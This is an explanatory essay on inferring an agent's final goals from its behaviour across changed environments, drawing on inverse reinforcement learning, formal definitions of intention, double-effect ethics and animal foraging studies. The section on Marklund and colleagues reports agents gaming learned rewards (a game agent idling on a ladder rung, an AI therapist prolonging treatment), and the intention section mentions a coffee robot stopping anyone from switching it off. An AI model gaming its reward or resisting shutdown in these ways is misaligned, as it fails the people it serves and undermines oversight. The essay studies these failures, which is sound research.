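# Varying environments to separate final goals from instrumental steps in observed behavior

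## Why does behavior in one setting not show what someone ultimately wants?

Agents want some things for their own sake and others only as a means to something else. An observer who sees an agent act in a single setting often cannot tell which is which, because both kinds of wanting can produce the same behavior. Economists and computer scientists have worked out the extent of this problem and how much an observer learns by changing the setting and watching again.

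Suppose a woman walks through a park to work each day because there is no other route. She may love the park, or she may be indifferent to it and cross it only to reach her office. Her walk would look the same either way, so her neighbors could not tell which is true even after watching her for twenty years.

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. A related notion in philosophy is intrinsic value, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* describes as the value something has "in itself" or "for its own sake". Intrinsic value concerns what is worth having, whereas a final goal is what an agent in fact wants, even if it isn't worth having. An *instrumental step* is an action or outcome that an agent wants only because it leads to something else it wants. The park is a *subgoal* for the woman, meaning an intermediate outcome she heads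 for on the way to another, whether or not she also values it for itself.

Formal work on this question uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to maximize numerical reward. The woman's *environment* consists of the states she can be in (home, park, work), the actions open to her, and the *transition law*, which is the probability of each next state after each action. Her *policy* is what she does in each state, or the probability that she takes each action there. Her *reward function* measures how much she wants each state or action for its own sake. Her *value function* measures how good each state is for her, including everything expected to follow. Later rewards usually count for less because of *discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every step of delay.

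The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) treats rewards as primary and values as secondary, because values are only predictions of reward. But agents choose by value, so a sensible agent accepts a dull or unpleasant state if enough reward follows it. An observer therefore can't tell from that choice alone whether the state is itself rewarding or only leads to reward later.

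*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behavior, using an assumption about how the agent chooses. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called the central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. In the extreme case, a constant reward function makes every action optimal and so fits any behavior. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies, but nothing guarantees that this function is the agent's own.

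### Two accounts of the same walk

Suppose each leg of the woman's journey takes one step, she receives a reward when she arrives at a place, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. She receives no reward for staying at home, and she does not turn back once she has set out.

On the work-only account, arriving at work is worth 10 to her and the park is worth nothing, so her walk has a return (the discounted sum of its rewards) of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the park-and-work account, the park is worth 4.5 and work is worth 5, so the return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. She leaves home under both accounts. Making home more attractive would not distinguish them, because under either one she would still leave if staying were worth 8 and would stay if it were worth 9.5.

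Now the town opens a street that leads directly from her home to her work in one step.

| Account | Reward for park | Reward for work | Return through the park | Return by the direct street | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Street |
| Park and work | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | Park |

Different accounts of a person's final goal can predict exactly the same movements on one map, so watching her there can't show which account is right. On a changed map, the same accounts may predict that she will be in different places the next morning, and where she actually goes is then evidence about what she ultimately wants.

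Anyone can manufacture such pairs by *potential shaping*, which moves reward between earlier and later steps in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the recipe in one line. Assign any number Φ, the potential, to each state. Then change the reward for a move from state s to state s′ by action a as follows, where γ is the discount factor:

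R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Giving the park a potential of 5, and home and work a potential of 0, turns the work-only account into the park-and-work account. The reward for moving from home to the park becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the reward for moving from the park to work becomes 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5.

The return stays the same because the added terms cancel along the route. The woman gains 4.5 on entering the park, and on leaving it one step later she loses 5, which discounting has also shrunk to 4.5. On a longer route, the terms cancel this way at every intermediate stop, so only the potentials of the start and the end remain. She does not choose where she starts, and on an endless route discounting shrinks the end term to zero, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Jenner and colleagues in effect compare this to a hiker's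 potential energy, which changes by an amount that depends only on where a path begins and ends.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, who introduced potential shaping, also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, it is the only change to a reward function that is safe in every environment; any other can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about the environment. (Shaping strictly attaches reward to moves between places, so a shaped direct street would still pay 10. It pays 5 only if the observer takes the 5 to belong to work itself, however she gets there.)

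### Why watching longer does not help

The example has a single route and hardly any choices, so a richer record of behavior might show what the agent ultimately wants. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) examines the most favorable case, in which the observer knows the agent's policy, the transition law and the discount factor exactly. An observer who watched forever could learn the policy and the transition law by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state and where the action leads. These frequencies converge to the true probabilities, provided every action keeps recurring in every state. The paper assumes that the observer already knows the discount factor.

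Their agent is also unusually informative. It chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability, with a number λ that sets how random it is. Suppose λ is 1 and the woman leaves home on 90 percent of mornings. The odds are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so leaving must be worth about 2.2 more to her than staying in. A perfect maximizer would leave every day, and an observer would learn only that leaving is at least as good as staying. But the 2.2 combines whatever she enjoys at once with everything she expects afterwards, and an observer can't tell from the frequencies how much comes from each.

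The theorem makes this exact. Fix any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Now write down any value function v whatsoever. There is exactly one reward function f that makes v the agent's value function and π its best policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that action a may lead to)

Most of the proof is rearrangement. For an agent of this kind, λ log π(a|s) equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. Solving for the reward gives the formula. Cao and colleagues then check that v is the value function this reward produces by looking at the states where the true value exceeds v by the most and by the least. The gap in any state is a discounted average of gaps in later states, so the largest gap is at most γ times itself and cannot be above zero. By the same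 reasoning, the smallest gap cannot be below zero, so the true value equals v in every state.

Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function has n × k numbers. The policy provides only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in a state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. For three places with two actions each, the observer needs six numbers and gets three. Adding more actions does not narrow the gap, since each new action adds one observation and one unknown. One of the n free numbers never matters, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what this agent does. The others make no difference in the current environment but can matter if it changes.

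Economists had reached this result earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, traces it to Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work on dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions such as job changes. As Kang restates it, behavior under one transition law determines the reward only up to a potential, "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general ones. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, find that the reward stays ambiguous even when the agent gives unlimited feedback, and not only demonstrations, within a single environment.

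Econometricians often get around this problem by assuming that the payoff of one action in each state is known, which lets them determine the remaining payoffs from the data. In a model of bus maintenance that Kang cites, the known payoff is the cost of a new engine. Kang regards the assumption as only a normalization, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. But in the case of the woman in the park, the assumption would determine the conclusion. An observer who assumes that walking into the park is worth nothing in itself will arrive at the work-only account because of that assumption.

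The missing information has to come from somewhere else, and Cao and colleagues show that a second, sufficiently different environment can supply it.

### What a wrong guess costs

For some purposes the ambiguity does not matter. A robot built to retrace the woman's walk on the old map would take the same path under either account. But the ambiguity does matter for predicting what she will do when the map changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 against forecasting from past patterns because people's decision rules change when conditions change, so a pattern fitted under the old conditions may not hold under the new ones. A town planner who believed the park-and-work account would expect the woman to ignore the new street, and so might not build it.

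Misreading an agent's final goal also causes problems when someone acts on the agent's behalf. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that learns what a user, Alice, likes by observing her choices. Offered ice cream or vegetables, Alice takes the vegetables. She may enjoy them more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. If she has a sweet tooth and is worried about her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream, since cooking more vegetables would give her more of a food she dislikes.

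An assistant that rewards itself for Alice's means as well as her ends can depart badly from the route she would have taken, even if the environment never changes. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. Each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε and takes it to an instrumental step with reward −1. There it can stay or move on to the final goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The best policy is always to move on. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, values that Marklund and colleagues use for illustration, the wait averages 15 steps. A full round then averages 17 steps and gives a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19, or about 1.1 per step. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental step and stay there forever, receiving −1 each time.

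Measured from the common state, the final goal has a value of about 18.9 and the instrumental step has a value of about 16.8. The step is nearly as valuable as the goal because the goal comes next, even though the step itself has a negative reward.

Suppose an assistant works from a reward function that puts weight β on value and the remaining weight on true reward. At β = 0.13, the instrumental step earns about 1.31 and the final goal about 19.86. A full round earns (1.31 + 19.86) / 17, or roughly 1.25 per step, while staying at the instrumental step earns 1.31 per step. The assistant therefore stays there, and the human whose goals it was meant to serve gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. The weight on value needed to cause this falls as the goal becomes more rewarding and rarer. With M = 200 and an average wait of 100 steps, about 1.5 percent is enough. Marklund and colleagues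 prove that, in this environment, for any positive weight on value, a large enough M and a small enough ε make the worst policy score highest under the blended reward.

Potential shaping also rewards an agent for getting closer to its goal, but it leaves the best policy unchanged because the agent loses on departure the reward it gained on arrival. With the park potential of 5, a woman who lingered there would receive a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 per step. The blended reward instead gives her a reward every time she is at the instrumental step and never subtracts it later. Ng, Harada and Russell traced several known failures of hand-written rewards to added terms that were not potential-based. Marklund and colleagues describe an early case in which a simulated bicycle rider, rewarded for moving closer to its destination, learned to circle it indefinitely.

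A common way of learning rewards from people can produce the blended reward, even though nobody would write it on purpose. The method shows a person two short stretches of behavior, asks which is better, and fits a reward function on the assumption that the person added up the rewards inside each stretch. But people also consider what comes afterward, as someone choosing between two cars thinks about how each will age. Marklund and colleagues model a person who adds up the rewards in a stretch and then adds the value of the state where it ends. In this model, if each comparison is between single moves from the same state, and the comparisons together link all the states, the fitted reward function equals the value function up to a constant. In the three-state example with ε = 1/15, any M above about 1.08 is enough to make the assistant settle on the instrumental step for good. Longer stretches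 give a mixture of reward and value, and the outcome can be just as bad.

It is less clear how often this happens outside a three-state example. Marklund and colleagues prove their result about the worst policy only for that environment, and they expect their definition of a blend, a strict weighted average, to be too narrow for real cases. They name two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. It must contain high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, and high-value, low-reward states that it can visit without limit.

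The video game *Montezuma's Revenge* meets both conditions. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game, so the player can achieve the real goal at most once but can stand on the top rung for as long as they like. Marklund and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 in which an agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

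Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that treats patients who compulsively wash their hands. Its reward function is learned from people's choices between transcripts of professional therapy. In good therapy, a patient first holds off washing for a minute, then for longer. The reward function is therefore likely to reward short abstentions, but a cured patient leaves and brings no further reward. The therapist then gets the most reward by having patients abstain for one minute, week after week. Marklund and colleagues grant that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this fault, but the provider might then find the therapist stuck on some other step.

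## What follows when a step disappears once it is no longer needed?

If the woman takes the new street on the morning it opens, her neighbors will probably decide that she only ever crossed the park to get to work. Their reasoning rests on an argument with four premises and a more cautious conclusion:

1. In the old setting, the agent takes a step that leads to some outcome.
2. In the new setting, the agent gets that outcome with or without the step, and nothing else the agent cares about has changed.
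3. The agent knows about the change and chooses whatever it expects to like best.
4. In the new setting, the agent stops taking the step.
5. Therefore, the agent took the step at least partly for the sake of the outcome.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. An observer can see whether the agent takes the step but can't see everything the agent cares about, and a change that makes a step unnecessary usually changes other things too. If workmen dig up the park in the week the street opens, even a woman who would have kept walking there for pleasure will take the street instead, and her neighbors will think she never enjoyed the park.

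The conclusion includes "partly" because a step can have some appeal of its own and still disappear. Let s be the step's value to the agent for its own sake, c the burden of the time and effort it takes, and o the value of the outcome. In the old setting, the agent takes the step because s + o is greater than c. In the new setting, it gets o by doing nothing and s + o − c by taking the step, so it stops if s is less than c. The observer learns only that the step was not worth the time and effort without the outcome.

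Suppose work is worth 10 to the woman and she mildly enjoys the park, at 0.5. The park route gets her to work one step later than the new street does, which reduces the value of work from 10 to 9. She takes the street, and her neighbors can infer only that the park is worth less than 1 to her. If both routes took equally long, she would keep walking through the park.

### A definition of intention

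The *counterfactual test* checks whether an agent would still take a step if the outcome it leads to were certain anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into a definition of intention, which covers anything an agent acts in order to bring about, whether a final goal or an instrumental step. An agent intended an outcome if some other action, with that outcome guaranteed, would have been at least as good for the agent as what it actually did.

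In their simplest example, Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

The definition also separates what an agent wants from what it merely expects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the insurance pays 100 and the garage is worth 60 to him, he gains 40 from the fire. He would still light it if something else were going to destroy the car, because leaving the garage alone would gain him nothing, so he did not intend to destroy the car. But if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would leave the garage alone and gain 100 instead of 40, so he did intend to collect the money. Some legal definitions also count side effects that the agent was almost certain would happen, which they call indirect intent, but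 Ward and colleagues leave these out.

To fetch coffee, a robot has to get beans, work the espresso machine and stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee is ready. If any one of these were certain to happen without its help, the robot could skip that part of the plan. Under the definition, it therefore intends all of them, as well as the coffee. Ward and colleagues wanted this result because Hal Ashton's requirements for a legal definition of intent in algorithms include "means-end consistency", meaning that an agent that intends a result must also intend whatever has to come first.

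The definition is still in use, for example in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts it as part of an account of deception. But there are competing definitions, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem.

### Several reasons, changing circumstances and mistaken beliefs

The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, have her friends think well of her and get the tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her give. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, which she doesn't care about.

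Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 4 to her and the gift costs her 6, so giving is worth 12 − 6 = 6. If she could have the tax deduction without giving, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still give. The same is true of the other two benefits, so the simple definition implies that she intends none of them. But if she could have any two benefits without giving, keeping her money would be worth 8, so she would keep it.

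Ward and colleagues therefore consider sets of outcomes. An outcome is intentional if it belongs to a set that would make some alternative just as good if the whole set were guaranteed, but not if only part of it were. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to such a pair. The newsletter does not, because any set that works with the newsletter in it also works without it.

A different problem arises when a desired outcome happens by chance. A spy in an enemy navy sends signals to its submarines, hoping to lead them into a minefield that may lie to the east or to the west. Guaranteeing that the submarines go east would help the spy only when the mines are in the east, so the spy intends "going east" in some circumstances and not in others. The signal may also sometimes fail, and a submarine may then pick a direction at random and hit the mines, which the spy wanted but did not cause.

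The definition handles both complications by recording the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome and also keeping that set of circumstances as small as possible. The set excludes circumstances in which a submarine would have hit the mines whatever the spy did, because guaranteeing that it hits them would not improve any alternative.

In the full version, the agent follows a policy π and could have followed another policy π̂. Utility is a number for how good a result is for the agent, counting everything it cares about. The agent intends the outcomes in a set Y, in circumstances W, if

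expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ when the outcomes in Y take, in circumstances W, the values that π would have given them

and if no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. For Alice's charity, the left side is 6 and the right side is 8 once Y contains two of her benefits.

These expected utilities depend on a model of what causes what, and the agent's model may be wrong. Ward and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. An observer who knew the pedestrian's identity might conclude that Louis intended to kill him by driving that way, because Louis wanted his uncle dead, his driving caused the death, and he would have had no need to drive that way if his uncle had been certain to die anyway. But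 as far as Louis knows, the pedestrian is a stranger whose death gets him nothing he wants. The definition therefore uses the agent's own beliefs about causes, and given those beliefs, Louis did not intend to kill anyone with his car.

### When behavior alone is enough

An observer usually can't inspect an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral definition that doesn't require knowing them. It treats the agent as a rule that produces a policy for every change someone might make to its environment. The agent behaviorally intended an outcome of its present policy if it switches to a different policy when that outcome is guaranteed to happen whatever the agent does. The requirements about smallest sets stay the same.

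Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs under two conditions. First, the agent is *robustly optimal*, meaning that after every possible change it picks a policy with the highest expected utility. Second, the agent keeps its original policy only if that policy is strictly better than the alternative, so it switches when the two are tied.

The proof uses the fact that fixing an outcome at the value the present policy already gives it does not change what that policy earns. If the agent did not intend the outcome, its old policy is still better than the alternative after the outcome is fixed, so an optimal agent does not switch. If it did intend the outcome, the alternative is at least as good as the old policy once the outcome is fixed. An optimal agent switches if the alternative is better, and the condition about ties makes it switch if the two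 are equally good.

Both conditions are demanding. If watering cost Alice no effort, she might keep watering plants out of habit even when they would grow anyway, and an observer couldn't infer her intention from her behavior. Robust optimality also requires her to know about every change, because she can't choose the best response to a change she hasn't noticed. Ward and colleagues accept that real systems meet the conditions only roughly, but still apply the definition to a game-playing agent and a language model.

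### What the test should hold fixed

Philosophers came to the counterfactual test through a question about killing in war. The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. To apply the doctrine, we need a way to tell means from side effects.

The best-known pair of cases comes from Michael Bratman, in a passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*. Terror Bomber bombs a school to kill the children and terrorize the enemy population. Strategic Bomber bombs a munitions plant, knowing the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both want to win the war and expect the children to die, but only Terror Bomber intends their deaths.

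Jonathan Bennett had tried to define this difference for an earlier pair, a terror bomber and a tactical bomber who attacks a factory. In his 1980 Tanner Lectures, *Morality and Consequences*, he followed Elizabeth Anscombe's view that a person's intentions depend on which of their beliefs explain what they do. He proposed asking each bomber whether he would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber should answer yes, and the tactical bomber should answer no.

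Whether the bombers would still fly if they believed no civilians would die depends on which other beliefs change. If only the belief about deaths changes, both would fly, because the terror bomber still expects enemy morale to fall and the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory. If every belief causally connected with the deaths changes too, both would stay at home. The terror bomber would expect morale to hold. The tactical bomber thinks that destroying the factory is bound to kill civilians, so if he believes none will die, he must expect the factory to survive.

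Bennett concluded that the question should change only what would result from the deaths, not what would have caused them. The terror bomber then stays at home because lower morale would have resulted from the deaths, but the tactical bomber still flies because the destruction of the factory would not have.

This makes premise 2 more exact. A good test supplies the outcome and everything it leads to, but without its usual causes. If daily rain now guarantees that Alice's plants will grow, she may stop watering them because she hates getting wet. Ward and colleagues build Bennett's restriction into their mathematics by setting the outcome directly, which changes its effects but not its causes.

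Bennett asks what an agent would do if the outcome were unavailable, whereas Ward and colleagues ask what it would do if the outcome happened whether or not it acted. When the values of different outcomes add together, the two questions have the same answer, because in both cases the outcome no longer counts in favor of acting.

Bennett was unhappy that his own test drew such fine distinctions. The terror bomber needs the civilians to be lifeless only long enough for everyone to believe they are dead and for the war to end sooner. If they could come back to life afterward, he would still drop the bombs, so by the test he does not intend their deaths. Likewise, an arsonist intends only that a building lie in ashes until the insurer pays, not that it be destroyed permanently. Bennett called such results absurd and doubted that the notion of an intended means could have moral significance.

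*Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) shows a difficulty with insisting that the bomber kills people in order to make them appear dead. Someone who uses a flame-thrower to fight off an attacker may plausibly intend only to stop him, even though the flames are certain to kill him. But if killing is the bomber's means of making people appear dead, it may also have to be the defender's means of stopping the attacker.

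This precision is useful for inferring goals, though. The results are odd descriptions of what the bomber and the arsonist did, but they correctly identify which part of the outcome each man needed.

Ezio Di Nucci argues that the standard story of the two bombers leaves out too much about what they think. If they agree about what would help to win the war, it is unclear why only one of them sets out to kill children. If they disagree, Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school too had she shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. An observer who sees two agents take different steps therefore can't conclude that they have different goals, since they may differ only in their beliefs.

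### The earlier formal version and its flaw

Much of Ward and colleagues' definition comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In that paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. They introduced the smallest sufficient set to handle the case of a bomber who wants two people dead and would have planted his bomb for either death alone.

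They also showed that the answer depends on which alternatives the observer has in mind. A man can take a job that impresses his girlfriend, a job that pleases his parents, or no job. Both jobs pay $1,000. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing his girlfriend 3, pleasing his parents 2, and the work itself −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

He intends both to earn the money and to impress her when the alternative is having no job, because staying at home would be as good only if he got both for free (5 + 3 = 8). When the alternative is the other job, he intends only to impress her, because both jobs would pay him the same. An observer who offers him more ways to earn $1,000 is therefore testing something different from one who gives him $1,000.

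The flaw is in how Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get from caring about something to intending a particular result. A doctor who performs a dangerous operation wants to affect whether the patient lives, but if the operation fails, the doctor did not intend the patient's death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner exclude the death by saying that the agent intends the best of the results it considers possible.

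Ward and colleagues show that this can pick out the wrong result, using the example of an algorithm that chooses videos to keep a user watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm, but none of its choices can make the user fall asleep. By the earlier definition, the algorithm intends only the "watching" that happens while the user sleeps, not the watching that its choices bring about.

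Ward and colleagues reverse both verdicts by tying intention to specific outcomes in specific circumstances, as they did for the spy. They prove that, under their definition, an agent intends an outcome only if, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision actually caused that outcome.

### Repeating the test further up the chain

Neither definition was designed to identify final goals. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something that contributes to its utility, but the outcome can be anywhere on that path. Terror Bomber intends the children's deaths, the terror and the weakening of the enemy, and the test does not show which of these, if any, he wants for its own sake.

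One remedy is to repeat the test on the outcome it has just identified. Suppose Alice's plants are tomatoes, and she stops watering them once they are certain to grow. Her neighbor can then leave a basket of equally good tomatoes at her door every morning. If Alice stops tending the garden, she was growing the plants at least partly for the tomatoes, and the neighbor can next ask what she wants them for. If she keeps tending it, she gets something else from it, perhaps the pleasure of gardening or something to talk about with her friends.

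Repeating the test matters most when an agent wants something both for its own sake and for what it leads to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades at 10, a job at 10, and studying at −1. By studying, the student can get good grades, which lead to the job.

| What is certain without studying | Value of not studying | Value of studying | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
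| Nothing | 0 | 19 | Studies |
| The job | 10 | 19 | Studies |
| Good grades, and so the job | 20 | 19 | Stops |

A student whose grades are guaranteed will stop studying whether she wanted them for themselves, for the job they lead to or for both, so an observer can't tell which. The observer also needs a second test, in which the job is guaranteed but the grades still depend on her work. She keeps studying in that test, so the grades matter to her for some reason besides the job.

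Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own definition also gives the wrong result in this example. As the table shows, the student stops studying if the grades are guaranteed, but not if only the job is. The smallest sufficient set therefore contains only the grades, so the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job, although she wants it as much as the grades. They fixed this by adding her sense of accomplishment to the model as a separate outcome of good grades. Feeling accomplished and having the job then also form a smallest sufficient set.

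An observer who keeps supplying outcomes one at a time needs a way to know when to stop. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test in *Discovering Agents* that could provide one. They cut off everything the outcome leads to, then check whether the agent still responds to changes in how the outcome comes about. If it does, it values the outcome for itself.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right.

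If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, it learns to head left in order to end up on the right. It might do this because it likes the right-hand square, or because it is more likely to get cheese there. If the experimenters then make the chance of getting cheese the same in both squares, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, because its position no longer affects anything it wants. Being on the right was therefore only an instrumental step. By the same test, the cheese is a final goal, since the mouse adapts when the experimenters move it and, in the model, the cheese leads to nothing further that could explain this.

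Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies what an agent values if the agent chooses optimally in every situation and breaks ties consistently. The proof also assumes that the experimenters can make any outcome depend on its causes in any way they like, and that the agent can learn about each change. The mouse could need many trials to learn about each one.

Even then, the result depends on which outcomes the experimenters included. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits what the agent values, the procedure labels whatever leads directly to it as the final goal. If they had left the cheese out of their model, they would have concluded that the mouse valued its position for its own sake. Someone who added the mouse's hunger might find that the cheese, too, was only a means to being full. The experiment with the ice can rule out the right-hand square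 as a final goal, but it can't establish that the cheese is one, because the mouse might stop seeking the cheese if it no longer led to some other outcome that nobody has tested.

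## When does a step's persistence or disappearance mislead?

An agent may keep taking a step it never wanted for its own sake, or drop one it did want for its own sake. The woman's neighbors could misread her behavior in either case after the new street opens.

| Observation | Tempting conclusion | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps walking through the park | She wants the park for its own sake | She buys coffee at a stall there, hasn't heard about the street, would have to pay to use it, or goes the old way out of habit |
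| She takes the street | The park was only an instrumental step | She loved the park until recently, has had enough of it for now, or enjoyed it only while it was on her way |

The neighbors can often find out by making another change, but the right change depends on the rival explanation they have in mind.

### Steps that outlast their purpose

Ignorance of the new street is the easiest explanation to check. The neighbors can walk the woman down it once and see whether she changes her route.

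She may also keep walking through the park because switching would cost her more than she would gain. Suppose the street has a gate, and a key costs 30. Getting to work is worth 10 to her by the street and 9 through the park, so she would gain 1 each morning by switching. If she is leaving her job in 20 working days, she would gain only 20 from the key, so she keeps walking through the park even if she doesn't care about the park itself. If the neighbors give her a key and she still goes through the park, the price of the key was not what kept her there.

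If she goes for the coffee, they can move the stall to the new street. But they may not know what else she gets from the park. Biologists have had the same difficulty with animals. Many animals work for food even when the same food is free beside them, a behavior called *contrafreeloading*. *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage in Healthy and Feather Damaging Grey Parrots* lists reports of it in mice, pigs, giraffes, Siamese fighting fish and many other species. These animals don't need to work for the food, so an observer might conclude that they like working.

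In *Free food or earned food*, Inglis, Forkmann and Lazarus (1997) proposed that the animals are also collecting information. The best place to feed today may not be the best tomorrow, and an animal that keeps trying other places will know where to go next.

Bean, Mason and Bateson (1999), in *Contrafreeloading in Starlings*, tested this by also letting the birds get the information without digging. Each of eight starlings had a dish of turkey crumbs and a second dish with 50 grams of crumbs mixed into 400 grams of sand. To eat from the second dish, the bird had to pierce a thin plastic sheet and dig. The sheet was transparent for four days and opaque for another four. The birds ate more from the sand than from the dish of plain crumbs when the sheet was opaque, and more from the plain crumbs when it was transparent. Birds that simply liked digging should have dug about as much under either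 sheet, so these birds seem to have been digging partly to find out what was there.

Bean and colleagues' second experiment gives the information account weaker support. Twelve other starlings fed from four dishes with differently colored rims. One dish held only crumbs, two held sand with a quarter or an eighth crumbs, and one held only sand. The researchers then removed the best dish and filled the other three with sand alone. The birds reliably went first to the color that had been second best, so they had learned something useful about the poorer dishes. But birds that had rarely fed from those dishes did not do noticeably worse, and making the birds hungrier beforehand reduced their digging without any apparent loss of knowledge. A few pecks may have been enough to learn about each dish, and if so, information does not explain the rest of the digging. With 12 birds, though, a small difference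 in knowledge would have been hard to detect.

The information account's predictions can also be unclear. In an experiment that Bean and colleagues describe, gerbils worked less for food when its quality varied greatly from session to session. The experimenter's explanation was that information soon went out of date. But Bean and colleagues point out that the account could equally have explained the opposite result, because in a constant environment there is soon nothing left to learn. Changing the setting can't test for a second end if either result would be consistent with one.

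Another possible explanation for why the animals work, described in *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task*, is that success at a task is rewarding because it increases an animal's sense of control over its surroundings. Both this and the information account could be true. The behavior also varies between species. Cats prefer free food (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021, *Domestic cats (Felis catus) prefer freely available food over food that requires effort*). Pet dogs will work for food but don't prefer to (*Domestic pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) do not show a preference to contrafreeload*).

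Habit can keep a step going even when the agent gets nothing from it, so a step that persists is not necessarily a final goal. Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, describes rats that had learned a long, difficult path to a goal and kept using it for a time after experimenters opened a short one, even after they had learned the short one. He also describes a mollusc that burrows in time with the tides and continues the rhythm for several days in a laboratory with no tides.

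An observer who suspects a habit can wait for it to fade, but this may take a long time. In another experiment that Allport cites, researchers irritated rats' ears so that the rats kept cleaning them. A month into the experiment, the ears had healed but the rats were still cleaning them very often. Blocking the old path is a quicker check. An agent that wants the path for its own sake has a reason to look for a way around the obstacle, whereas one that is following a habit does not.

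### Means that become ends

Allport was mainly interested in a different kind of persistence, in which a means becomes an end. He called this *functional autonomy*, where a motive grows out of an earlier one but no longer depends on it. For example, a man who went to sea to earn a living may still long for it years later, when he is a wealthy banker. A good workman can't bring himself to do a careless job, even when nobody would praise him for a careful one and high standards cost him money.

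If the banker goes sailing every weekend, his friends may be right that he now wants to be at sea for its own sake. But they would be wrong to infer that he first went to sea for that reason. If he had inherited a fortune in his first month aboard, he might have gone straight home. His continued sailing is evidence of what he wants now, and his friends can't learn what he wanted at twenty by changing his setting again.

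The closest substitute is to study other people. A shipping company could offer a comfortable income for life to new recruits and to veteran sailors, and see who stays. If the recruits leave and the veterans stay, the love of the sea may have grown with experience. But the veterans may also have loved the sea from the beginning, while those who didn't had already left.

The psychologist William McDougall objected that, if means can turn into ends, the skills people practice most should become their strongest drives. Yet adults usually walk, talk and dress for some further purpose. Allport accepted this criticism of an earlier version of the idea, and answered that people practice a skill for its own sake only until they have mastered it. A child who is learning to walk will walk for the sake of it, but loses interest once walking is automatic. Nobody finishes learning a science or perfecting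 a craft, so an interest in one can last a lifetime.

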